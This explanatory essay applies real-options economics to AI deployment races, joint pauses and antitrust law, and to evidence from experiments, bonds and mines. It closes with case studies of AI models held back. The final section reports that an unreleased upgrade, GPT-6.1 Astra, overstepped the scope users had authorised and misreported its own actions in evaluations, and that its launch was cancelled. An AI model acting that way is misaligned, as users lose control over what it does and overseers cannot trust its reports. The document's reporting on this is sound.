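Suppose deploying costs 10, the AI has a 0.9 chance of being safe, the follower gets no share of V, and a catastrophe costs each side 500. The preemption threshold is 11.1 and the survival threshold is 66.7. If V is 50, the leader's expected payoff is 45 − 50 − 10, or −15, and the follower's is −50. Each player would rather lead than follow, even though leading loses 15 on average. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

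Doubling the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 raises the survival threshold to 122.2 and leaves the preemption threshold at 11.1. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of values at which the players race at an expected loss, without discouraging either from racing.

This range exists whenever the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold. Cancelling π and rearranging gives

D > S I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]

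If the follower gets nothing, any positive cost of catastrophe is enough, but if the follower gets a fifth of the value, the cost has to exceed 33.3 in this example. The condition printed in the paper also contains V, which should not appear in a comparison of two thresholds. The gap that grows with D is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, but the paper subtracts them in the opposite order.

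Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war, and with it the loss D. D therefore stays in the comparison between striking and waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's race, waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys anyway.

The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe. If one thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Tan calls the benefit the "saviour premium":

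saviour premium = D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

Suppose the player puts its own chance of safety at 0.90 and its rival's at 0.88. With a catastrophe cost of 500, the premium is 10, which equals the cost of deploying, so the preemption threshold falls to zero. A player with these beliefs becomes keener to deploy first as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan therefore expects that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, could speed up the race. Under the same formula, a player that trusts its rival more than itself becomes less keen to deploy first as the catastrophe gets worse. If it puts the rival's chance of safety at 0.92, the threshold is 22.2, double its value when the player trusts both equally.

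Tan's model doesn't price the option to wait. V moves at random in the model, but neither threshold depends on V's volatility or growth, because both thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. They show when a player would rather lead than follow a rival that is about to deploy, but not what another quarter of testing would be worth if the rival might not deploy at all.

### A rival in the release example

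Adding a rival to the release example can fill this gap. The rival has a model with the same possible flaw and releases it during the next quarter with probability h. If the rival releases, it takes the whole market, and a flaw costs the developer 500, the same as if the developer had released its own model. If the rival doesn't release that quarter, it never enters the market. If the developer releases now, it takes the whole market, and its expected gain is still 40.

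Waiting for a perfect test is worth 82.8 if the rival holds back. If the rival releases, the developer earns nothing and has a 0.1 chance of losing 500, for an average loss of 50. The advantage of waiting is therefore

(1 − h) × 82.8 − h × 50 − 40 = 42.8 − 132.8h

Waiting is better if h is below about 32 percent. If the rival is equally likely to release at any time, that limit corresponds to a rival release that is, on average, about eight months away, and waiting is better if the average is longer. If the test catches only half of flaws, the limit on h falls to 18 percent, and the average must be more than about 15 months.

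The cost of a flaw doesn't cancel out here. A larger loss makes the developer willing to wait in the face of a more threatening rival:

| Loss from a flaw | Value of releasing now | Waiting is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 3% |
| 500 | 40 | 32% |
| 1,000 | −10 | 51% |
| 5,000 | −410 | 85% |

Waiting prevents the harm only if the rival doesn't cause it instead, so the loss matters in proportion to 1 − h. Tan's cancellation is the special case where h equals 1, the only case in which the loss drops out. Releasing now is then better by 90, however large the loss is.

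The case Tan worries about can still arise when the rival's release is uncertain. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and h is 60 percent. The developer loses 10 on average by releasing now, 26.9 by waiting for the test, and 60 by never releasing. Its best choice is therefore to release now, even though it expects the model to do more harm than good.

The decision now depends on h, which the developer has to guess. It should wait if h is 25 percent and release if h is 40 percent, and it could easily believe either figure about a secretive competitor. A developer that overestimates its rivals may release too early even if it has judged its own model correctly.

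### When both sides can hold back

The calculation above takes the rival's behaviour as given. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace, and reaches a different result from Tan's. The first country to finish gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

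Suppose the other country is careful. Accelerating gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average from the better chance of winning, but costs c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the winner gets 100, the runner-up gets 20 and x is 0.25, the right side is 20. With a shared cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. With a shared cost of 30, a country gets 60 if both are careful and only 50 if it accelerates alone, so neither wants to accelerate while the other is careful, and a large enough catastrophe does deter the race in this model.

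The two papers agree that a country does better to accelerate once the other side is racing. With a shared cost of 30, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 10 if it is careful and 30 if it accelerates too. The difference stays 20 whatever the shared cost is, which is Tan's cancellation again. Tan explains the disagreement between the papers by saying that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

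The release example shows how much depends on trust. Suppose two identical developers each decide whether to release now or run the perfect test for a quarter. If they release at the same time, they split the market. The developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 41.4 | −50 |
| Developer releases now | 40 | −5 |

If both developers wait, neither gains by releasing alone, because waiting is worth 41.4 and releasing first is worth 40. Both releasing is also stable, since neither gains by holding back alone. If the loss were 400 instead of 500, releasing while the rival waited would be worth 50, and each developer would have a reason to stop waiting. Joint waiting is stable only if the loss is at least 486.

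Even with a loss of 500, the developer should wait only if it is at least 97 percent sure that its rival will wait too. It needs much more confidence than in the previous example because a rival that waits still takes half of the market later. With a loss of 1,000, it needs to be only about 47 percent sure. A worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, but only between developers that have some reason to trust each other.

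Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and conclude that countries can cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the risk of catastrophe and the gap in capabilities. Its model has four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, or they may need trust to reach the pause they both prefer. In the fourth, the leading country pauses out of self-interest, because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the other keeps racing.

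Abraham and colleagues add that restraint is easier to sustain when the finish is far off. In their version with many rounds, the countries also earn something from ordinary AI while the race continues. With a shared cost of 10, restraint fails in a single round. Over many rounds, if there is a 90 percent chance in each round that nobody finishes, restraint becomes stable once a country earns about 1.1 more per round from the careful pace than from accelerating alone. If that chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more per round. Cooperation therefore gets harder as the finish approaches, which is also when the risk is greatest.

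The RAND model assumes that both countries agree on the risks and have the same payoffs. A country that thinks the shared cost is 10 will accelerate even if its rival thinks the cost is 30 and would have preferred to hold back.

### Liability, prize sharing and monitoring

Tan proposes changing the payoffs so that deploying first is less attractive. A planner who counted the harm to both sides would deploy in the earlier example only once V reached 122.2, far above the preemption threshold of 11.1. Private liability can close this gap because it falls only on the leader and so doesn't cancel out. If the leader has to pay an extra 500 when its AI is unsafe, the preemption threshold rises to 66.7. An extra 1,000, twice each side's loss from a catastrophe, raises it to the planner's 122.2.

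Nobody could collect such a payment after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed a model without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and he expects liability to work best for disasters that are severe but survivable.

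The deposit could be much smaller than he suggests. Under his formula, the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in ten, but it would lose the proposed deposit after any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of 100 deters as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000. The difficult part is then certification, which has to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

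In the release example with one rival, an extra penalty of 500 for releasing a flawed model raises the limit on h from 32 to 70 percent. If the extra penalty is 900, waiting is at least as good as releasing, no matter what the rival does.

Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share very large profits from AI, which reduces the reward for going first. In Tan's example, the preemption threshold reaches the planner's level if the follower gets about 45 percent of the value. With equal shares, nobody has a reason to go first, because the leader pays the cost of deploying and gets no more than the follower.

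Equal shares could therefore delay even a safe system indefinitely, as each side waits for the other to pay. Tan accepts some excess delay as a safety margin, arguing that society can recover the benefits later. Bostrom's calculation challenges this, since people who die during the delay would never receive those benefits.

Sharing the gain has a similar effect in the release example. If the two developers split it equally whenever both reach the market, the limit on h rises from 32 to 92 percent.

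Better information about rivals can help a developer even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose h, the chance that the rival releases this quarter, is 40 percent, so without monitoring the developer would release now for an expected value of 40. If monitoring could show whether the rival was going to release this quarter, the developer would wait in the 60 percent of cases where it was not, and release now in the other 40 percent. Its expected value would rise to 65.7, so the monitoring would be worth 25.7.

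But monitoring also lets a developer see when its rival is nearly ready. Tan expects this to cause a final sprint, in which the side that is behind deploys an unsafe system before it loses everything. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing. Abraham and colleagues put more weight on monitoring, because restraint depends on each side being able to show it is keeping its word.

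### Joint pauses and antitrust law

The most direct remedy is for rivals to agree to wait. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in 2026. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would only change who was in front.

An agreement between developers to pause jointly might be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause could be treated this way because the developers would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

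The hotel example shows why courts are suspicious. If the two companies agreed to wait the full three years, they would gain 30 and 10 instead of 10 each, and guests would wait two more years for a hotel. Competitors can profit from a joint delay that doesn't improve safety, so their willingness to wait doesn't prove a good motive.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally risky. Developers that need to be 97 percent sure of each other will want firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which are evidence of an agreement. The legal risk is lowest if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and highest if they sign a formal pact. In an intermediate design, each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses.

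Courts may not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with companies trying to prevent catastrophic AI risks, but the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages could still deter them.

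The issue reached court in September 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

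Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claim that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their case therefore depends on showing that the executives made an agreement rather than merely expressed the same opinion.

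The developers differed on whether they needed legal protection. Amodei had written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but didn't need to take part in them. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. None of the four companies immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment on the suit.

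An antitrust exemption had powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust protection (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

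Some lawyers think developers can already cooperate more than this dispute suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) instead supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

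Joint testing and shared security research are easier to defend than a joint delay, because they don't require anyone to withhold a product. They can improve the test in the release example but don't change h.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of capability, developers who stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with each other. But a US law would not bind foreign developers. The developer in the release example would still lose by waiting if a foreign rival had more than a 32 percent chance of releasing the same flawed model within the quarter.

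## Experiments and field data on how people use options to wait

Backward induction assumes that whoever holds an option takes the better action at every node. Real holders may act too early, wait too long or overlook the option, which makes the right to wait worth less to them than the lattice implies. Economists have looked for such errors in laboratories, where they can calculate the best decision exactly, and in the records of borrowers, mining companies and oil drillers, where they have to estimate it.

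### Students who learned to wait

In *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), later published as *Learning to wait* (2009), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson turned McDonald and Siegel's investment problem into a computer game for 69 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In each round a student could invest once, at a known cost between 50 and 110 points. The project's value started at that cost and moved up or down five times a second, with a slight tendency to rise. A student who invested earned the value minus the cost. Each move also carried a small chance of ending the round, and a student who hadn't invested by then earned nothing.

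Each student was in one of four groups, which differed in how much the value moved, how strongly it tended to rise and how likely the round was to end. In every group, the best plan was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin, which varied between groups. Each student played 80 rounds for money.

| Best margin over cost | Average margin, rounds 1–20 | Average margin, rounds 61–80 |
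|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 49% | 26% | 37% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 80% |

These averages are estimates, because 56 percent of rounds ended before the student invested, so the researchers couldn't observe what margin the student was waiting for. This happened most often to the most patient students. Oprea and colleagues corrected for it with a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Without the correction, the average for the last group over all 80 rounds would have been 36 percent instead of about 60 percent.

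Students with a strong reason to wait invested much too early at first. They improved with practice, but the two middle groups were still well short of the best margin at the end. The last group reached it only on average, and the standard deviation of its members' individual margins had risen from 21 to 82 percentage points.

Students also reacted too weakly to the features of the project that should have mattered most. Roughly doubling the size of the moves, which raises volatility, should have added 32 percentage points to the margin but added only 22. A higher chance of the round ending should have cut the margin by 31 points but cut it by only 20.

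Most of these errors reduced earnings only slightly. The second group invested at an average margin of 31.5 percent over the whole session. Under the formula for the launch threshold, a student in that group who always invested at this margin would have lost about 6 percent of the best possible earnings, while one who always invested at 10 percent would have lost about half.

The students couldn't have calculated the best margin, so Oprea and colleagues examined how they learned to approach it. After investing, a student could watch the value keep moving until the round ended. Students tended to raise their margin after seeing that a later investment would have earned more, and to lower it after missing an opportunity. In simulations, these adjustments brought margins close to the best one in every group.

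The students got close to the best margin partly by luck. They seemed to react more strongly to losing a point by waiting too long than to losing one by acting too early, though the difference could be due to chance. Simulated players who reacted equally to both kinds of loss ended up much further from the best margin in three of the four groups.

### Three investors and one project

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) added rivals to the same game. Their 72 students played ten rounds alone, 25 rounds in groups of three and another ten alone. In the group rounds, the first to invest took the whole project. Costs ranged from 50 to 80, and each student knew only their own.

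When playing alone, half of the students should have waited until their project's value exceeded its cost by 50 percent, and the other half until it did so by 80 percent. At the average cost of 65, that meant investing at about 98 or 117. In the opening rounds, which they played alone, the median student invested at about 80 in the first group and 87 in the second, again too early. With rivals, the median fell to 66 or 67 in both groups, so students with the more promising project no longer waited longer, as game theory predicts.

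The student with the lowest cost won the project about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 percent. This was efficient in the game, because a low cost was a real advantage. A developer whose costs are low because it does less testing would also tend to win.

Experience with rivals also made students less patient. At the start of the group rounds, they invested when the value was about 7 or 8 points above their cost, close to the equilibrium for players who all add a fixed amount to their costs. This margin then fell by between 0.1 and 0.2 points a round. In the earlier experiment, students playing alone had learned to wait longer.

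The students who came second and third lost only the chance of a gain. The game therefore doesn't test how people behave when a rival's hasty investment could harm everyone, as the rushed release of a flawed model could.

Competition can give firms a reason to wait. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which firms in an overcrowded market each waited for the other to leave. The less efficient firm tended to leave first, at about the time the theory predicted. Players behaved similarly whether the experimenters described the stakes as gains or as losses.

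### Calls with negative prices

Bond prices also provide a test of whether investors value embedded options correctly. *To call or not to call?* explains that until 1984 the US Treasury usually issued its long-term bonds in callable form. The Treasury could generally call them during their last five years, after giving notice.

The market's implied value for such a call is the price of an equivalent plain bond minus the price of the callable one. In the earlier example, the plain three-year bond was worth 100.03. If the callable bond had sold for 100.50, the call's implied value would have been minus 0.47, as if investors were paying extra for a bond the issuer could redeem early.

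Longstaff (1992), in *Are Negative Option Prices Possible?*, found that the prices of callable Treasury bonds often implied a negative value for the Treasury's option to call them. A trader could try to profit by selling the callable bond and buying the plain one. The trade could lose money if the Treasury called bonds when it shouldn't, but neither the Treasury's record, taxes, nor differences in how easily the bonds traded explained the prices. Longstaff suggested that the cost of selling borrowed bonds might have stopped traders from correcting the prices, but could not explain why the prices had become wrong.

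Some of the puzzle came from measurement. Jordan, Jordan and Jorgensen (1995), in *A Reexamination of Option Values Implicit in Callable Treasury Bonds*, used a different method and found that the option values were generally positive. Few of the negative values were larger in magnitude than the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell.

Bliss and Ronn (1997) reconciled these results using prices from 1926 to 1995. Mispricing was more common in some periods than in others, and some callable bonds were underpriced rather than overpriced. Both errors occurred mainly when interest rates were far from the level at which calling would break even. The issuer's decision is then nearly certain, so volatility has little effect on the option's value, and we can infer little from the bond's price about how investors value uncertainty. Similarly, if a developer releases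 a model that is almost certainly sound, we can infer very little from that decision about how much it values further testing.

Some negative option values were not measurement errors. Jordan and Kuipers (1997), in *Negative option values are possible*, studied a bond due in 2014 that the Treasury could call from 2009. The estimated value of its call option was negative on nearly every day for eight months from August 1993. They connected this to trading in Treasury bond futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds at a later date. Demand for a bond can therefore distort the apparent price of its call option.

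The Treasury seems to have used its call options fairly well. Bliss and Ronn calculated how low volatility would have to be for the Treasury to gain nothing by waiting to call. By this standard, which also allows for the required notice, many of its past calls were optimal.

### Cities that refinanced too early

American cities did much worse. A city usually can't call a callable bond until several years after issuing it. If interest rates fell in the meantime, the city could arrange an advance refunding. It sold new bonds at the lower rate and put the proceeds in a trust, which paid the old bond's coupons until the call date and then redeemed it. This lowered the city's interest payments immediately but committed it to calling the old bond even if rates rose again.

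In *Advance Refundings of Municipal Bonds*, Ang, Green and Xing (2015) give the example of a city that has a 6 percent bond with a face value of 100 and six years left, which it can call at 100 in three years. Rates have fallen to 4 percent. To fund a trust that will pay off the old bond, the city has to issue 105.55 of new debt, on which it pays 4.22 a year instead of 6. It saves 1.78 a year but has to repay an extra 5.55 at the end. The net saving is worth 4.94 today, or about 4.7 percent of the new debt. The government finance officers' professional association advised its members to consider a refunding when the saving was at least 3 to 5 percent, so this one would probably meet that threshold.

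But if rates stay at 4 percent, the city can wait three years, call the bond then and save the same 4.94. The association's rule compares refinancing now with never refinancing, and leaves out refinancing later. If the rate rises to 8 percent by the call date, the old debt will be worth only 94.85. A city that waited can leave it outstanding, while a city that did the advance refunding will pay 100 to redeem it.

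A developer would make the same mistake in the release example if it released the model because 40 is more than zero, without noticing that waiting for the perfect test is worth 82.8.

The published version of the study (Ang, Green and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 206,000 bond issues, with a total face value of $582 billion, that cities and other local governments refunded in advance between 1995 and 2013. About 85 percent of the transactions lost money in present-value terms. The average loss was 2.66 percent of face value, and losses totaled more than $15 billion before fees.

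Ignorance of the option explains only part of this. Even if the right to wait had been worth nothing, more than half of the transactions would still have lost money. But over 96 percent of them reduced the issuer's payments in the short term, by an average of 1.41 percent of face value a year. Most local governments have to balance their operating budgets and can't borrow for everyday spending. An advance refunding let them get around that restriction.

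Refunding increased when the immediate savings were larger and when governments were short of tax revenue. Whether the transaction gained or lost value overall had little effect on it. Some officials may therefore have known they were acting too early, and accepted a loss for future taxpayers to avoid raising taxes or cutting jobs at the time.

The estimated loss depends on the method. The estimate in the 2015 draft, which includes only the lost option value, is between 7.2 and 9.2 billion dollars. Most transactions lost little, because the call date was close or rates were unlikely to rise far enough to matter. The 5 percent of transactions with the largest losses accounted for roughly three quarters of the total.

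Practitioners disputed the findings. A 2013 draft concluded that advance refunding always destroys value, which Bond Case Briefs' *Advances in Advance Refunding* (2017) called a "stunning assertion." But the published study finds that a substantial share of the refundings in the 1990s created value. Bond Dealers of America, a trade group, cites figures from the finance officers' association showing that more than 9,000 advance refundings saved taxpayers over $14 billion between 2012 and 2017. Both sides may have calculated correctly, because a refunding can save money compared with keeping the old bond until it matures and still lose money compared with waiting for the call date.

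Congress ended the tax exemption for advance refundings in 2017, but some governments kept refinancing early with taxable bonds. Kalotay and Luby (2023) compared the savings from these transactions with what the issuers would have saved by waiting for the call date and issuing tax-exempt bonds. Waiting would have saved almost 60 percent more, though part of the difference comes from the tax exemption. They recommend that debt managers compare the immediate saving with the value of the option they would give up.

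Local governments also make the opposite mistake of waiting too long. Koutney, Snyder and Williams cite a 2022 study by Chen, Cohen and Liu in which municipalities lost sizeable sums this way. They also cite Gao, Lee and Murphy, who found that advance refundings became more common in places that had lost the local newspapers monitoring their governments. Budget pressure and weak scrutiny are more plausible causes of the two errors than a general preference for acting early, which would not explain waiting too long.

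### Mines, wells and apartments

The owner of a gold mine can close it when the gold price is low and reopen it later. Since closing and reopening both cost money, the owner should not respond to every change in the price. For example, the owner might close the mine when gold falls to 300 dollars an ounce but reopen it only when the price rises to 400. Between those prices, the owner should leave the mine as it is.

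*When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) studies the opening and closing of 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. As the gold price fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce between 1988 and 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. Few reopened when the price recovered. With other variables at their averages, a mine that had been open the year before had a 91.5 percent chance of being open, compared with 16 percent for a mine that had been closed.

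Higher volatility should make owners less willing to close a mine, because the price is more likely to recover. Moel and Tufano found a small effect of this kind. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94 percent. A manager who looked only at current profits would have ignored volatility. For closed mines, the effect on reopening was in the predicted direction but too weak to distinguish from chance.

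They also used the data up to 1996 to predict which mines would be open in 1997. The option model was right for 91 percent of mines, compared with 72 percent for the assumption that no mine would open or close. This difference was not statistically significant, but the model correctly predicted 78 percent of the changes.

Whether a mine stayed open also depended on its owner's other businesses, although the basic theory treats each mine separately. A mine was more likely to stay open if its owner's other mines had low costs, even when those mines were in another state or province, so shared facilities probably weren't the reason. A profitable company may simply put off an unpleasant decision.

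Managers who disliked change would also leave open mines open and closed mines closed, which makes the main result harder to interpret. Moel and Tufano acknowledge that in their data they cannot distinguish this reluctance from a higher cost of closing. The mines open and close roughly as the theory predicts, but this does not prove that their managers calculate the value of waiting.

Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, provides stronger evidence about the size of the response. When the expected volatility of oil prices changed, Texas drilling companies adjusted their activity by about the amount that is optimal in theory. Ignoring those changes would have been costly. The volatility implied by the prices of traded oil options also explained their decisions better than volatility measured from past oil prices. The drillers or their advisers were apparently using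 publicly available market information about future uncertainty.

Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied natural gas drilling and found that what a company's peers did was as important as volatility in explaining when it drilled. A company can learn about its own land from a neighbour's well, but it may also copy its neighbours to avoid looking slow. A rival's AI release could likewise show other developers how a particular kind of model behaves in use, or it could just put pressure on them to release.

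Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, studied uncertainty and competition in 1,214 condominium developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. A one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of returns reduced the probability of building by 13 percent, about as much as a 9 percent fall in prices. But developers no longer delayed in response to risks specific to a project when it had many potential competitors nearby. This matches the laboratory result that students with rivals stopped waiting longer for a more promising project.

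In copper mining, uncertainty has encouraged companies to invest rather than delay, and has lowered the price at which many mines opened. The overall effect of uncertainty depends on which other options come with the investment, as it does for a model that its developer can withdraw.

### Few decisions and one-sided feedback

Drillers and mine owners followed the theory much more closely than cities did, even though cities could also look up the interest rates they needed. The difference seems to come from what each decision maker gained or lost. A driller that ignores volatility loses its own money. A city official who refinances too early gets an immediate saving in the budget, while the lost option appears nowhere in the accounts and later taxpayers bear the cost.

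An AI developer's position is more like the city's. The developer soon receives the revenue from an early release, while the harm that a longer review would have prevented may appear much later or fall on someone else. The municipal evidence therefore suggests that a developer short of cash is especially likely to release too early, even if its managers understand the value of waiting.

A developer also lacks the information that drillers had, because it can't look up a market estimate of how much the next review will reveal. The students had even better information, since the experimenters explained the exact probabilities and wrote them on a whiteboard. The students still accounted for only about two thirds of the effect of changes in volatility and in the risk of the round ending.

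The students' improvement over 80 rounds is the result least likely to carry over to model releases. The perfect test is worth 42.8 more on average than an immediate release, but a developer might not learn this from a few releases. If it releases five models without testing them, each with a 0.1 chance of a flaw as in the release example, there is a 59 percent chance that all five are sound. It would then have gained 100 each time instead of the 92 it would have earned by waiting, and might conclude that a review wastes 8. Over 80 releases the developer would almost certainly encounter a flaw, but a single flawed model could do irreversible damage long before the 80th.

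The students' way of learning could make this worse, because they adjusted after each round to the error they had just seen. A developer that waits can see the sales it missed and the rivals that overtook it, but if the harm from releasing too early is delayed or hard to trace, the developer may never learn of its mistake.

Testing improves the developer's feedback as well as its decision. If the developer in the release example runs the perfect test on every model, each failed test reveals a flaw that an immediate release would have let through. But nine in ten models will pass, and for those the quarter's delay will look wasted.

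## What AI developers have done when they held models back

The economists who studied refunded bonds and gold mines could compare hundreds or thousands of decisions. AI developers have publicly described only a few decisions to hold a model back, and these involved different kinds of model and different dangers. They are best treated as individual case studies, which can give a rough idea of what a delay costs but can't establish how often developers wait or whether waiting works.

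### Two waits before publishing weights

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a plausible continuation of any passage. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

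OpenAI used the time to watch for misuse of the smaller versions and to let outside researchers study the larger ones. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest model seemed to add little danger from more believable text. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. Each release was a separate, irreversible decision that supplied evidence for the next. But this evidence was limited, because a larger model may be able to do things that a smaller one can't.

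In August, before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 wasn't a commercial product, so the delay cost OpenAI little revenue. The delay mainly hurt researchers who wanted to study the full model.

In March 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman promised a new open-weight model within months. He postponed it in June, and on July 11 he postponed it again, without setting a date, to run more safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back after publishing them. On the same day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, so developers who wanted one didn't have to wait for OpenAI.

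On August 5, OpenAI released its model in two sizes, 25 days after the second postponement. Before the release, its researchers had deliberately trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. The model still stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. This test counts as a real review because a worse result could have stopped the release.

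### A model for defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, but did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model's hacking abilities were too advanced for a broad release. It instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable model.

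The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which also develops rival models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits under the programme. That is the clearest figure for the arrangement's cost to Anthropic, though it excludes the sales lost by not offering the model to everyone. Anthropic set no date for a general release, but said it wanted to offer models of this class more widely once it had suitable safeguards.

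Anthropic already believed that this model was dangerous and waited for others to prepare, whereas the developer in the release example waits to find out whether its model is dangerous. Suppose that three months of partner access lowered the loss from a flawed release from 500 to 200, but the developer learned nothing about the model. Waiting would then be worth 0.92 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200), or 64.4, compared with 40 for releasing now. Anthropic does not control how quickly defenders act or how soon attackers find a substitute.

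### A cancelled upgrade

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI had cancelled the launch by September 29.

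*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's Saachi Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. The upgrade was attractive because the model was better at working unsupervised, but both faults matter more in a model that works that way.

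OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so cancelling the upgrade gave up only the difference in value between the two models. This makes withholding much easier to justify. In the release example, releasing breaks even when the chance of a flaw is one in six. If the developer already sells a similar model and the new one would add only 10, the break-even chance falls to about 2 percent. A company that releases upgrades every few weeks can therefore justify rejecting one on fairly weak evidence that wouldn't be enough for a company with a single product.

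By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This ended customers' wait, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had fixed the problem. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove its cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement held up beyond those tests, so a better score for GPT-6.2 on the same two evaluations would be only partial evidence of a fix.

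Barez welcomed the cancellation but didn't want such decisions to depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes failed. He also noted that OpenAI's published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how close OpenAI's decision was.

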